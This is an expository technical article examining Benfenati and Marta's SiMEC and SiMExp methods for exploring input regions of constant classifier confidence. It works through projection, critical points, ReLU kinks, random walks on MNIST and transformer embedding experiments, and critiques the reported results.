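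A trace that is projected back onto the training square can continue, but it leaves its level. For the function exp(x² + y − 2), the level through (0.25, 0.25) is the parabola y = 0.3125 − x², which leaves the square through the bottom edge at x = 0.559. A projected trace then slides along that edge to the corner (1, 0), and the exact function rises from 0.185 to 0.368 as it does. With a tolerance of 0.02, the trace would be out of the band by x = 0.644.

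Benfenati and Marta made a similar comparison with their trained network and found that, just outside the square, the curve without projection was closer to the true parabola than the projected one. They accept that continuing outside is sometimes impossible, as when an input is a temperature and the walk would take it below absolute zero. They also warn that after either a projection or an exit, the energy and length of a path no longer measure its accuracy.

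Holding the limited input fixed during the Newton correction avoids this error only if other inputs can compensate. On the bottom edge of the square, only x can change, and only x = 0.559 gives the right output, so the trace has to end.

Projection does much less harm to a crossing, because the path doesn't have to stay on any level. In the logistic example, a path that projects at the top edge slides right along it, and 3x + 4y keeps rising until the path reaches the corner, so it passes through every missing level without leaving the square. The path can still get stuck where the gradient points straight out of the range, because each projection then returns it to the same point. It therefore makes sense to stop traces at the edge, project crossings, and end a crossing when its position no longer changes.

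Both rules depend on the right limits. The limits for pixels are known exactly, but transformers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which they convert pieces of an image or text. Benfenati and colleagues project embeddings into a box that they acknowledge is wider than the range of real embeddings, so a point inside the box may not correspond to any real input.

### The gaps between traces

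The procedure returns a list of points, which can look like a solid area in a plot if the traces are close enough together and the dots are large enough. When Benfenati and Marta doubled δ to 2·10⁻⁶ in the sine experiment, separate curves became visible. Lines 2·10⁻⁶ apart would merge in any plot, so each crossing must have taken many steps.

Neighbouring traces are about ε̃/|∇f| apart, so the gap is ten times wider where the slope is ten times smaller. Traces that are close together near the starting input can therefore be far apart where the network is nearly flat.

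The network's output inside a gap remains unknown. Between traces at 0.920 and 0.925, the confidence probably stays near those values, but it could drop to 0.80 in a small patch that no trace touches. Closer traces make this less likely but don't rule it out. A limit on the slope would, because if |∇f| is at most L throughout the gap, the output at distance d from a trace differs from the output on the trace by at most Ld. Certified methods provide such guarantees for whole volumes.

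The list also doesn't directly show whether a new input belongs to the region. One evaluation shows whether its confidence is in the band, but not whether it is connected to the starting input. A simple test is to evaluate the network at many points along the straight line from the new input to the nearest stored point. If the confidence stays in the band, the new input very probably belongs to the region. If it leaves the band, a curved path within the band may still connect the two points.

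For two-dimensional inputs, a flood fill on a grid is a simpler way to find the region. It divides the permitted range into small square cells and begins with the cell that contains the starting input. It then evaluates the network at the centre of each neighbouring cell, adds the cells whose confidence is in the band, and repeats this from each added cell until it finds no more. It needs no gradients or eigenvectors, and its errors do not build up from cell to cell.

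Flood fill also takes little computation. In the sine experiment, the whole rectangle contains about 126,000 cells of width 0.01, while a single trace from one side to the other takes more than six million steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. For the disc of radius 0.617, a flood fill needs about 12,000 evaluations, while traces 0.01 apart would need 1.2 million steps at δ = 10⁻⁴. Newton corrections reduce this to about 12,000 steps of length 0.01, each with two gradients, so the two methods then need similar amounts of computation.

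The flood fill would have filled the gap in the logistic example, because it spreads in every direction instead of along one path. But it can't resolve detail finer than a cell, so it can miss a passage narrower than 0.01, or jump across an equally narrow barrier and join two separate regions. Tracing with short steps can follow a thin region that falls between cell centres.

A grid needs too many cells to be practical with many inputs. With 100 cells per input, two inputs give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. The 2021 procedure doesn't extend easily either, because with three inputs each level is a surface, which one curve can't cover. Benfenati and Marta noted in the 2021 paper that the same approach becomes very demanding as the number of inputs grows, and their later versions take a random walk on each level instead of tracing all of it.

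## Kinks, flat areas and regions that split

SiMEC and SiMExp assume that a level set is a smooth surface with the same number of null directions at every point. In a trained classifier, this assumption can fail at single points, over flat areas, or along the boundaries where units switch on and off.

### What tracing assumes

In their 2022 theory paper, Benfenati and Marta require every activation function to be smooth and invertible, like the sigmoid, and every weight matrix to have full rank. A wide matrix has full rank if no row is a combination of the other rows, and a tall matrix has full rank if no column is a combination of the other columns. They conclude that the number of null directions is the same at every input, so a level set has no corners, crossings or changes of dimension.

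The rank condition itself costs little. Matrices that violate it make up a set of volume zero, so random weights almost never do.

The conclusion is too strong, though. The function f(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Both of its weight matrices have full rank, but its output peaks at 0.462 when x = 0, where the derivative is zero. The proof works when no layer is wider than the one before it. Here the hidden layer turns one number into two, and the output layer subtracts one from the other, which creates the peak.

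Such a peak is a critical point, and so are dips and saddles. With two inputs, every closed level curve has a critical point inside it, because the function must reach a highest or lowest value there. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) shows that a network with two or more inputs cannot approximate any function whose level set has a bounded piece, such as a closed curve, if none of its hidden layers has more units than there are inputs. Benfenati and Marta's two-input networks could learn circles because their hidden layers had five or more units, but networks of that width are no longer guaranteed to be free of critical points.

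A network also needs enough width to give a class separate regions. In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) prove that each class has a single connected decision region if no layer is wider than the one before it, the weights have full rank, and the activation function is strictly increasing and takes every real value. Their proof works backwards through the network, showing that the inputs each layer maps into an open connected set also form an open connected set.

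The same argument applies to a confidence band. With two classes and a single score, the inputs to the last layer whose score lies between two limits form a slab, which is connected. The network inputs in the band are then connected too, so the band region is the whole preimage of the slab. Nguyen and colleagues give counterexamples showing that this can fail with just one more hidden unit than input dimensions.

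### One region or two

The function p = σ(3 − (x² − 1)² − y²) shows how a critical point can split a band region. The confidence has two peaks of 0.953, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a saddle of 0.881 between them at the origin. From the saddle, the confidence rises to the left and right and falls above and below. The level at 0.92 consists of two closed curves, one around each peak.

Suppose the starting input lies on the right-hand curve. With ε = 0.02, the band runs from 0.90 to 0.94, and its preimage is two separate rings, each surrounding a peak where the confidence is above 0.94. With ε = 0.05, the band runs from 0.87 to 0.97, which includes the confidences at both peaks and the saddle, so the preimage is one region without holes.

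| Half-width ε | Preimage of the band | Band region |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.0326 | two rings | the right-hand ring |
| 0.0326 to 0.0392 | two discs | the right-hand disc |
| above 0.0392 | one joined region | all of it |

The preimage grows smoothly with ε, but the band region doesn't. Raising ε from 0.039 to 0.040 doubles the region's area from about 1.9 to 3.8, because the band's lower edge drops from 0.881 to 0.880 and passes the saddle between the two peaks. A user who picks a round number for ε has no reason to expect this jump. If the peaks corresponded to two types of patient, the region would change from covering one type to covering both.

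With ε = 0.02, a tracer that starts on the right never reports the left-hand ring. That is correct by the definition of the band region, but the user doesn't learn that half of the inputs in the band are elsewhere. (Sampling can find such pieces.)

With ε = 0.05, the 2021 procedure can miss part of the region. From the starting point (1, 0.747), its path across the levels runs down the line x = 1, over the peak and out the other side. Traces that start at levels below 0.881 go around both peaks, but those that start above 0.881 go around only the right-hand peak. The procedure therefore misses the area around the left-hand peak where the level is above 0.881, which is 44% of the region (1.89 out of 4.29).

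The gradient has no horizontal component on the line x = 0, so no gradient path crosses that line, although a long step could jump over the saddle. Adding starting points on the original level therefore doesn't help here, though it does when a path leaves the permitted range too early. New crossings also have to start from the outer traces, on both sides of the line.

The general rule comes from Morse theory, the study of how level sets change shape. For a smooth function with bounded level sets, pieces appear, merge or vanish only when the level passes the value at a critical point. The pieces of a band change in these ways only when one of its edges passes such a value. For example, a third peak with a confidence of 0.89 would add a new piece as soon as the lower edge fell below 0.89. With many inputs, lowering that edge past the value at a saddle can join two pieces only if the function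 curves upwards in exactly one direction there.

The rule can fail when level sets are unbounded. For example, the function xy² − y has no critical points, but its level set at 0 has three pieces and every other level set has two, because one piece moves off to infinity. Limiting the inputs to a bounded range keeps the level sets bounded, but a region can then also split at the edge of that range. In the sine experiment, the two red areas of an ideal classifier separate where the decision boundary touches the edge of the rectangle, and that point need not be a critical point.

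### Flat areas

A tiny but non-zero gradient causes numerical trouble because the non-zero eigenvalue of the pullback metric contains the square of p(1 − p). Benfenati and Marta note that a computer treats an eigenvalue as zero if it is below machine epsilon, the relative precision of the arithmetic. Machine epsilon is about 1.2·10⁻⁷ in single precision and 2.2·10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. The last column of the table gives the logit slope, per unit of input, above which the eigenvalue exceeds the single-precision limit.

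| Confidence | p(1 − p) | Its square | Logit slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.074 | 5.4·10⁻³ | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 9.8·10⁻⁵ | 0.035 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 1.0·10⁻⁶ | 0.35 |
| 0.999941 | 5.9·10⁻⁵ | 3.5·10⁻⁹ | 5.9 |
| 0.999999 | 1.0·10⁻⁶ | 1.0·10⁻¹² | 345 |

The sine experiment started at a confidence of 0.999941. Its logit rises by about 19 per unit of y on average, so the eigenvalue should be near 1.3·10⁻⁶ and pass the test even in single precision. With a slope of 5 it would fail, and the program would treat every direction as null. SiMEC could then step straight up the gradient, and SiMExp would have no direction left to follow.

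The harm this does depends on the length of the walk. If the program counts eigenvalues below λ₀ as zero, it accepts directions in which the output changes by up to √λ₀ per unit of distance. For handwritten digits, Benfenati and Marta set this threshold to 10⁻⁵, which allows a change of 0.0032 per unit. A walk of length 10 could change the output by 0.032 and leave a band with ε = 0.02, even with exact arithmetic. To prevent this on a walk of length L, λ₀ has to be below (ε/L)², which is 4·10⁻⁶ here.

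With ten classes, the non-null directions shrink unequally because the gradient of each class's probability contains that probability as a factor. One of their test images is a "4" with confidence 99.7%, for which the probability of "9" is 5.32·10⁻⁴, and the square of this is 2.8·10⁻⁷. Unless the scores are steep, a direction that mainly shifts probability between "9" and other unlikely classes falls below the threshold and counts as null.

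Tracing in logits removes the factor p(1 − p) and solves the problem for one class. In a network with several classes, the logit of class k is zₖ − ln Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the other classes. The program should compute this logit from the raw scores, because in single precision the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17.3, and a logit computed from that probability is infinite.

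To keep all m probabilities fixed, the program can hold constant the m − 1 differences between one reference score and each of the others. Holding all m raw scores constant would be too strict, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Using logits also makes Benfenati and colleagues' default step, 1/√λ, less extreme. With a logit slope of 19 and a confidence of 0.999941, the step computed from the confidence is about 890 units, while the rectangle in the sine experiment is 6.3 units wide. The step computed from the logits is 0.053 units, and it no longer grows as the confidence approaches 1.

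Logits don't help where the network is flat before its output layer. This happens when the hidden units saturate or when the units that matter are all switched off.

### Kinks and activation regions

The ReLU function returns max(0, s), so a ReLU unit is on when its input s is positive and off otherwise. Leaky ReLU replaces the flat part with a small slope, such as 0.1s. Both have a kink at zero, where the derivative jumps. The 2022 theory excluded ReLU because of this kink and offered smooth substitutes. Transformers often use smooth activation functions such as GELU, and Benfenati and colleagues rely on this smoothness.

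ReLU units divide the input space into activation regions, and the same units are on throughout each region. Within a region, each logit is a linear function of the input, so its gradient is constant and its level sets are flat. A straight step along a null direction therefore leaves the logit unchanged, whatever the step's length, until it crosses the region's boundary.

The number of null directions can change at a boundary. Benfenati and Marta's 2024 paper gives the example of ReLU(3x) with three inputs. Where x is positive, two directions are null and each level set is a plane. Where x is negative, the output is zero, all three directions are null, and the level set is a half-space. A walk that starts in the half-space can step over the boundary because the metric there does not indicate how close the boundary is. The paper's remedy is to count the null directions after each step and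 stop if the number changes.

In a test with ReLU(x − y + z), the method gave the expected shapes. From (1.85, 1.30, 1.50), where the unit is on, the traced points lay on a plane parallel to the boundary. From (1.85, 1.30, −1), where the unit is off, the points spread in all three directions. In a similar test with two inputs, 5,000 steps of length 0.01 covered only a small part of the flat half-plane, and three runs from the same point took different paths.

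Counting null directions does not detect the kink in leaky ReLU, because the slope is never zero and their number is the same on both sides. For a single layer, Benfenati and Marta also compare the derivatives of the activation function before and after each step. (Their formula for leaky ReLU has a minus sign in the negative part, which would make the function V-shaped.) In the general case, they compare every entry of the metric with its previous value and stop if any entry changes by more than a threshold τ. They suggest τ = Lδ, where L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the map.

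This threshold has the wrong scale, since making the output 100 times larger makes the metric 10,000 times larger but τ only 100 times larger. With a sigmoid or softmax output, the metric also varies inside a region, so this mismatch could make the check stop a trace that has crossed no boundary. The check is also slow, because the metric of a 784-pixel image has 614,656 entries. Recording which units are on takes far less work, because the network computes this anyway.

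### Does a level set stop at the boundary?

The checks depend on the claim that an equivalence class lies entirely within one activation region. If this is true, a trace that crosses a boundary must contain an error, and it is right to stop it.

The function f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + y is a counterexample. Its zero level is the line y = 0 for x ≤ 0 and the line y = −x for x > 0. The two pieces meet at the origin and form one connected curve, although the ReLU is off for x < 0 and on for x > 0. An ordinary network with hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(y + 10), and an output that adds them and subtracts 10, computes f exactly wherever y is above −10. Its weight matrices have full rank.

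The claim does hold for the full output of a single ReLU layer. If a unit is on at one input and off at another, it outputs a positive number at one and zero at the other, so the two output vectors differ. With leaky ReLU, the unit's two outputs differ in sign. Benfenati and Marta extend this result to whole networks by applying it backwards, one layer at a time. But later layers can map different hidden vectors to the same output. In the example, (−1, 0) gives the hidden values 0 and 10, while (1, −1) gives 1 and 9. Both pairs sum to 10, so f is zero at both points. The extension works only if the later layers map different hidden vectors to different outputs, and they generally don't in a classifier with hundreds of hidden units and ten outputs.

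Stopping at the boundary therefore discards valid parts of the region. On the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, a trace of the zero level from (−1, 0) stops at the origin after covering 41% of the curve. A network with many units has many more boundaries, so a trace may end after a short distance. Benfenati and Marta recommend leaving out the check when there are many inputs, because it is slow and numerical errors blur the boundaries, but the loss of valid parts of the region is a better reason to leave it out.

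A trace that continues across the boundary needs a correction. A step of length 0.01 from (−0.002, 0) ends at (0.008, 0), where f = 0.008. On a smooth curve of radius 1, the same step would miss the curve by only 0.00005. One Newton correction with the new gradient, (1, 1), moves the point to (0.004, −0.004), which is exactly on the level because f is linear there.

Sharp corners cause a different error. The zero level of 3|x| + y is a spike with its tip at the origin. A trace that comes up the left side must turn 143 degrees to go down the right side. SiMEC's sign test reverses any direction that turns by more than 90 degrees, so the trace heads back up and to the left, crosses the line x = 0 again and climbs along it, away from the level. A shorter step doesn't help, because the whole turn happens at one point. With two inputs, rotating the gradient a quarter turn gives the right direction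 on both sides.

Benfenati and Marta also exclude max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, because they wrongly consider it discontinuous. It is continuous because max(a, b) equals a + ReLU(b − a), so a tracer can treat it like any other kink. The method does fail for an activation function that jumps, such as a step from 0 to 1. The function's derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so the metric is zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to find where the output changes.

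Regions can also split at kinks. The function |x| − |y| has a saddle at the origin, where the two pieces of a positive level set meet as the level falls to zero, but its gradient has length √2 wherever it exists. A program that looks for splits by searching for small gradients would miss this one. In a ReLU network, it also has to check the points where activation boundaries meet.

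## Images and text: tracing in many dimensions

With only two inputs, a single trace can follow a whole level curve. For an MNIST digit, holding all ten class probabilities constant leaves 775 directions in which the image can change. No algorithm can list the points of a set with that many dimensions, even coarsely, so Benfenati and Marta replaced the full trace with a random walk. They and three colleagues later applied the walk to transformers.

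### Why no search can cover the level set

Benfenati and Marta first consider the obvious extension of SiMEC. At a point with D independent null directions, the algorithm steps forwards or backwards along all of them at once. Each point therefore leads to 2^D new points, one for each combination of signs, and k rounds produce 2^(Dk). With their count of D = 774, ten rounds produce 2⁷⁷⁴⁰ points, or about 10²³²⁹. The corrected count of 775 makes the total about 1,000 times larger.

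Many of these points coincide. On a flat level set, ten steps forwards or backwards along one direction can end at only 11 positions, so 774 directions give 11⁷⁷⁴ distinct points, about 10⁸⁰⁶.

A cleverer search would not help, because even a coarse sample needs too many points. Suppose the user wants only one point from each combination of "lower half" and "upper half" along the 775 directions. There are 2⁷⁷⁵ combinations, or about 10²³³. A computer checking a billion points a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4·10²⁶, fewer than one combination in 10²⁰⁶.

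The difficulty comes from the number of dimensions, not from the network. In the same paper, Benfenati and Marta trace the level sets of a network that predicts a power plant's output from four measurements, including temperature and humidity. These sets have three dimensions, so a grid with 100 positions per direction needs only a million points.

### A random walk instead

At each step, the many-dimensional version of SiMEC follows a random combination of the null eigenvectors and produces one new point, whatever the dimension.

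A random walk could return to images it has already visited. Benfenati and Marta estimate the probability of this at about 0.06% for MNIST and conclude that practically every step reaches a new image. Their estimate uses the theory of walks on a grid, where each step moves one unit along one of D axes. For large D, the probability of ever returning to the start is about 1/(2D), which is 0.065% for D = 774. Most of that is the chance that the second step undoes the first.

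This is true, but the level set is so large that the walk misses nearly all of it, which is also why the walk rarely repeats itself. A thousand steps produce a thousand images but amount to little more than one step per dimension. Along any null direction chosen in advance, the walk typically ends only about 1.1 step lengths from where it started, so the images don't show how far the region extends in that direction or whether it has holes.

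To measure how far a region extends, a walk has to keep its direction. Suppose a user wants to know how much the background of a digit can brighten before the confidence changes. The algorithm would start with the direction that brightens every background pixel, remove the part that changes the output, and take a step along what remains. It would repeat this at each new point until the pixels reached their limits or nothing remained of the direction. The same method can guide a walk from one photograph towards another.

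### Random steps and drift

Choosing a new random direction at every step also makes the drift harder to control. If a function's level sets are spheres, each step of length δ along a null direction adds δ² to the squared radius r², as on the circle, so K steps add Kδ². A random walk of K steps typically ends δ√K from its start, so the error in r² equals the squared distance from the start, whatever the step size.

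A walk that starts on the sphere with r² = 0.125 and ends 0.1 away from its starting point raises r² to about 0.135, whether it takes 100 steps of 0.01 or 10,000 steps of 0.001. A walk that keeps its direction gets as far from its start in 100 steps of 0.001 and adds only 0.0001 to r².

For other functions, the drift is roughly half the squared distance from the start times the average second derivative along the null directions. Shorter steps reduce the drift only by keeping the walk closer to its starting point. A random walk meant to go far therefore needs the Newton correction, which moves each new point back to the level.

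### Digits that keep their class

Benfenati and Marta tested the walk on a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture. Their network had two convolutional layers with 5-by-5 filters, each followed by average pooling and ReLU, and then three fully connected layers. After ten rounds of training, it classified 98% of the digits correctly.

They ran SiMEC for 1,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁴ from an image of a zero and an image of a five. The network gave the displayed zeros a confidence of 99.78114% and the displayed fives 99.63834%. They add that this holds if δ is small enough.

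They then ran SiMExp with the same settings from an image of a four. The probability of "4" fell from 99.69651% to 29.71972%, and the probability of "9" rose to 70.54823%. The two final figures total more than 100%, so at least one must be a misprint. They say the final picture resembles a nine and cite the network's classification as confirmation.

If each direction has length 1, the printed settings are too small to produce a visible change. 1,000 steps of 10⁻⁴ cover a distance of at most 0.1, while changing a single pixel from black to white on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1. Either the steps were much longer than printed or the picture hardly changed. If the picture hardly changed, it would be an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it, and the network's label could not confirm that the picture shows a nine.

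The step length also matters for the SiMEC result. With directions of length 1, the random walk would end about 0.003 from its start. Noise of that size would also barely change the confidence, because in 784 dimensions only about 1/28 of a random direction's length lies along the gradient. With a logit slope of 10, the noise would change the confidence of the zero by about 0.0003 percentage points. The constant fifth decimal is evidence that SiMEC does better than noise, but only over a very short distance.

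### Walking in embedding space

Text cannot change in small steps, since no word is one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". But a transformer first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, which can change continuously. A vision transformer does the same with patches, the small squares it divides an image into. Benfenati and colleagues therefore start the walk after the embedding layer and treat the rest of the transformer as the network to trace. In December 2025 they presented a revised version of the 2024 method, with new experiments, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

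The user chooses which patches or tokens may change. Each step follows a single randomly chosen eigenvector rather than a random combination of them. SiMEC uses a null eigenvector, and SiMExp uses a non-null one. The algorithm then projects the result into a box of permitted embeddings.

The 2025 version has a new rule for the step size. Benfenati and colleagues set

δ = η √(λ_min / λ_max),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the metric, λ_min the smallest non-zero one, and η a multiplier chosen by the user. The ratio λ_max/λ_min is the condition number, which measures how unequally the output responds to different non-null directions. For example, eigenvalues of 0.04 and 0.000004 give a condition number of 10,000 and a step of 0.01η.

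The 2024 preprint used a default step length of 1/√λ_max, and twice that for SiMExp. The new rule fixes one fault of that default because its ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the output. However, the ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the input either, which is a new fault. If all embeddings were 100 times larger, the level sets would also be 100 times larger, but the steps would stay the same length.

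Like the old default, the new rule does not account for how sharply the level set bends. With one output, the metric has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so the ratio is always 1 and δ equals η everywhere. On the circle of radius 0.354, the default of η = 1 gives a step almost three times the radius. With several classes, δ also depends on the threshold below which the program treats an eigenvalue as zero, because that threshold determines which eigenvalue is the smallest non-zero one.

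The box has an upper and a lower limit for every number in an embedding. The upper limit is the sum of all the positive weights that feed into that number, as if every input with a positive weight were 1 and every other input 0, plus the largest positional value, the part that encodes where a token or patch stands. For text, this makes the box far too wide. Each position holds exactly one token, so each number in a real embedding includes only one token's weight. If the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and half the weights are positive, the upper limit adds up 15,000 of them. A walk could go far beyond any real word without leaving the box.

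In the preprint, Benfenati and colleagues also use the largest eigenvalue for each token or patch to measure its importance, since it shows how strongly a small change there can affect the output. They compared these scores with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for labelling a text as hate speech. The average cosine similarity was 0.707, compared with 0.700 for an existing method called Relevancy and 0.583 for another called Attention Rollout. The lead over Relevancy is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.3 between sentences, though they take the result as proof that their method is more effective.

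### Turning embeddings back into pictures and words

People cannot read an embedding, so the method needs a decoder. For images, Benfenati and colleagues build the vision transformer with an invertible embedding layer, and the decoder reverses that layer. A decoded pixel's brightness can still fall outside the permitted range because the box doesn't exactly match the range of real images.

For text, the decoder uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT's later layers turn an embedding into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the decoder uses these probabilities to pick a token. If the model under study is a classifier, these layers come from a word-predicting BERT with the same architecture. For both images and text, the decoded parts replace only the patches or tokens that the user allowed to change.

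The text decoder predicts a word from the altered embedding and the rest of the sentence, instead of looking up the token with the closest embedding. Its choice therefore also depends on which words usually occur in that context. Since words are discrete, a range of embeddings decodes to the same word, so a walk can move a long way without changing the text and then change a word in a single step.

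### What the transformer experiments found

The 2025 experiments use four data sets. Two are image sets, MNIST and CIFAR10, with a separate vision transformer for each. CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The other two are text sets, both used with pre-trained BERT models. Measuring Hate Speech has three classes (neutral, offensive and hate speech), and WinoBias consists of sentences for testing gender bias, in which the model predicts a hidden word. Each run had 1,000 steps, with η = 1 or η = 10. In the main experiments, all patches of an image could change, but in a sentence only the token with the most influence on the prediction could change.

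The plots in Benfenati and colleagues' conference slides give these average probabilities:

| Data set | Original class, SiMEC | Original class, SiMExp | Top class, SiMExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.878 | 0.705 | 0.825 |
| Hate speech | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0.833 |
| WinoBias | 0.610 | 0.503 | 0.586 |

With SiMEC, the average for the original class stayed constant, and that class still ranked first. The average fell with SiMExp, most of all for hate speech, where another class often ranked first.

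Benfenati and colleagues also count how often two classes swap places in the ranking by probability. The averages per run of 1,000 steps are as follows:

| Data set | SiMEC, η = 1 | SiMEC, η = 10 | SiMExp, η = 1 | SiMExp, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 11.91 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 2.60 | 18.70 |
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 3.64 |
| WinoBias | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.25 |

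The 0.12 for CIFAR10 has a standard deviation of 0.33, as it would if about one run in eight had a single swap. The 18.70 has a standard deviation of 15.90, so individual SiMExp runs differed widely. With η = 10, SiMExp changed the predicted class at least once on every data set.

The two algorithms behave differently, as the theory predicts. But a count of swaps is a weak test of constant confidence, because the confidence in "cat" can fall from 0.88 to 0.60 without changing the ranking of the classes. The flat average is better evidence, though an upward drift in one run could cancel a downward drift in another. The largest deviation in each run would be the most useful figure for a band of ±0.02.

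The comparison method adds δ times the gradient to each embedding to stay in the class, or subtracts it to leave. In both cases it also adds a little random noise perpendicular to the gradient. With the same number of steps and average step size, Benfenati and colleagues find SiMEC significantly more effective at staying in the class and SiMExp at leaving it.

This comparison is too easy for SiMEC. The gradient is the direction in which the confidence changes fastest, so a method that follows it cannot hold the confidence constant. With the plus sign, the baseline raises the confidence, and most of the averages marked on its plots are above 0.93. Without the gradient term, the baseline would be a form of SiMEC, because only the perpendicular noise would remain, and for a single output every direction perpendicular to the gradient is null. Noise in all directions would be a more informative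 baseline, since most of that noise is nearly null anyway in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### Do the decoded inputs keep the confidence?

The classifier may make a different prediction for a decoded picture or sentence than for the embedding it came from. Benfenati and colleagues measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability that has to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other, weighted by how far it moves. The median distance was 0.0 for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp. If all classes count as equally far apart, 0.049 means moving 4.9 percentage points of probability.

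They conclude from the zero distance that SiMEC reliably generates alternative inputs. But a decoder that always returned the original input would also score zero, because SiMEC keeps the prediction on the embeddings constant. In their example from the hate speech data, the decoded sentence after 760 steps of SiMEC was identical to the original. Across all the experiments, the average difference in pixels or tokens from one step to the next was 0.0022 for SiMEC and 0.083 for SiMExp. Showing that SiMEC produces alternatives would require the distance to stay small for decoded inputs that differ from the original.

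In the same example, SiMExp changed the classification from offensive to hate speech. The decoder had replaced one noun with a full stop and the end of another word with "die", so the sentence was no longer grammatical. In an example from CIFAR10, the picture decoded after 750 steps of SiMExp still looked like a cat, but the network classified it as a dog. These examples show how inputs can change, but not how often the results look natural. Measuring that would take ratings by people or a separate model of typical pictures and sentences.

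Only 10.9% of the mismatches between the predictions for SiMExp's embeddings and for its decoded inputs later disappeared, after about 291 steps on average. Benfenati and colleagues suggest that longer runs could improve the agreement. They also find a correlation of 0.32 between the top-class probabilities on the embeddings and on the decoded inputs, but the average p-value of 0.08 makes this weak evidence that the two are related.

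An earlier test shows that decoding can also change the classification SiMEC is meant to preserve. In a preprint, Benfenati and colleagues took eight sentences and replaced each altered token with the decoder's five best suggestions. Some of the sentences that came from SiMEC received a different label from the original, even though SiMEC had moved along null directions. The level set contains embeddings, so a new sentence belongs to the band only if the classifier's confidence for that sentence falls within it.

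### How much of the region the walk visits

Benfenati and colleagues compare how widely the two algorithms explore. They reduce the embeddings to the few directions that account for 90% of the variation, then calculate the volume of a box enclosing the points of each run. SiMExp's boxes were about ten times as large as SiMEC's, with p-values below 0.001.

In many dimensions, small differences in side length produce large differences in volume. If the reduction keeps 20 directions, a box with ten times the volume has sides only 12% longer. Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge that the box overstates what the walk explored. The walk is 1,000 points and has no volume, and the ratio compares two walks with each other, not a walk with the region around it. So the experiments do not measure what share of the region SiMEC visited. By the counting argument, that share must be practically zero, so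 it is more useful to ask whether the visited points are typical of the rest.

The preprint's comparison of SiMEC with a simpler method has a similar problem. SiMEC took 339 seconds to produce 1,000 images from one digit. In the same time, a method that added noise and reversed direction whenever the label changed produced up to 36,000. Most were almost a single colour, and an average of 19 remained after Benfenati and colleagues removed images with very little variation in brightness. All of SiMEC's images passed this filter, but successive ones differ by only one step, so the 1,000 images are far from independent. The noise method also had no rule for keeping pixels in their permitted range, and a simple limit on brightness might have prevented many of its images from being removed.

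### What a step costs

On an H100, a powerful graphics processor, each step of the 2025 version took 0.050 seconds per patch for MNIST and 0.126 for CIFAR10. For text, each step took about 0.3 seconds per token, so a run of 1,000 steps takes about five minutes if it changes one token and more than an hour and a half if it changes all the tokens of a 20-word sentence.

Benfenati and colleagues report that each step takes O(n³) operations because it finds all the eigenvectors of the pullback metric, an n-by-n matrix. Doubling the number of inputs thus multiplies the work by eight. They plan to use partial decompositions to compute only some of the eigenvectors, since larger models have embeddings with thousands of numbers.

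SiMEC doesn't need this decomposition at all. It needs one random null direction, which it can get by taking any random vector v and removing the part that changes the output:

v_null = v − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jv.

The matrix JJᵀ is only m × m, and solving a linear system with it gives the combination of output gradients that produces the change Jv. Subtracting this combination from v leaves v_null, which satisfies Jv_null = 0. Computing JJᵀ takes the most work, about m²n multiplications when m is smaller than n.

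| Case | n | m | n³ | m²n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pixels, ten classes | 784 | 10 | 4.8·10⁸ | 78,400 |
| One BERT token, three classes | 768 | 3 | 4.5·10⁸ | 6,912 |
| Twenty BERT tokens, three classes | 15,360 | 3 | 3.6·10¹² | 138,240 |

These counts ignore constant factors, but the gap is too large for them to matter. The projection also saves memory. For 20 tokens, the pullback metric has 236 million entries, while J has 46,080.

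JJᵀ has no inverse if the outputs are all m probabilities, because they sum to 1. Using the m − 1 differences between raw scores solves this. The algorithms can also get everything else they need from this small matrix. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the pullback metric, and multiplying its eigenvectors by Jᵀ gives the non-null directions for SiMExp. The Newton correction uses the inverse of JJᵀ.

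Earlier work has also used the Jacobian. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) applies a singular value decomposition directly to the Jacobian of a vision transformer to separate the directions that change the model's internal representation of an image from those that don't.

Most of the computing time then goes to the Jacobian, which takes one backward pass through the network for each output. This is manageable for ten classes, even in a large model. A model that predicts words is harder because it has one output for every token in its vocabulary. Keeping about 30,000 outputs fixed imposes far more conditions than there are directions in one token's 768-number embedding, so in general no direction leaves every probability unchanged. If an algorithm still reports null directions, they are directions in which the output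 changes by less than the algorithm's threshold.

Holding fewer outputs constant reduces the computation. In a test for gender bias, for instance, only the probabilities of "he" and "she" may matter. Holding those two constant takes two backward passes per step of the trace, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

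## Sampling and certified boxes as alternatives

A trace starts at one input and produces a list of points, with no guarantee about the space between them. Sampling instead draws realistic inputs with the chosen confidence, whether or not they connect to the starting input. Box methods search for a range for each feature such that the confidence stays in the band whenever every feature is within its range.

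### Sampling inputs with a chosen confidence

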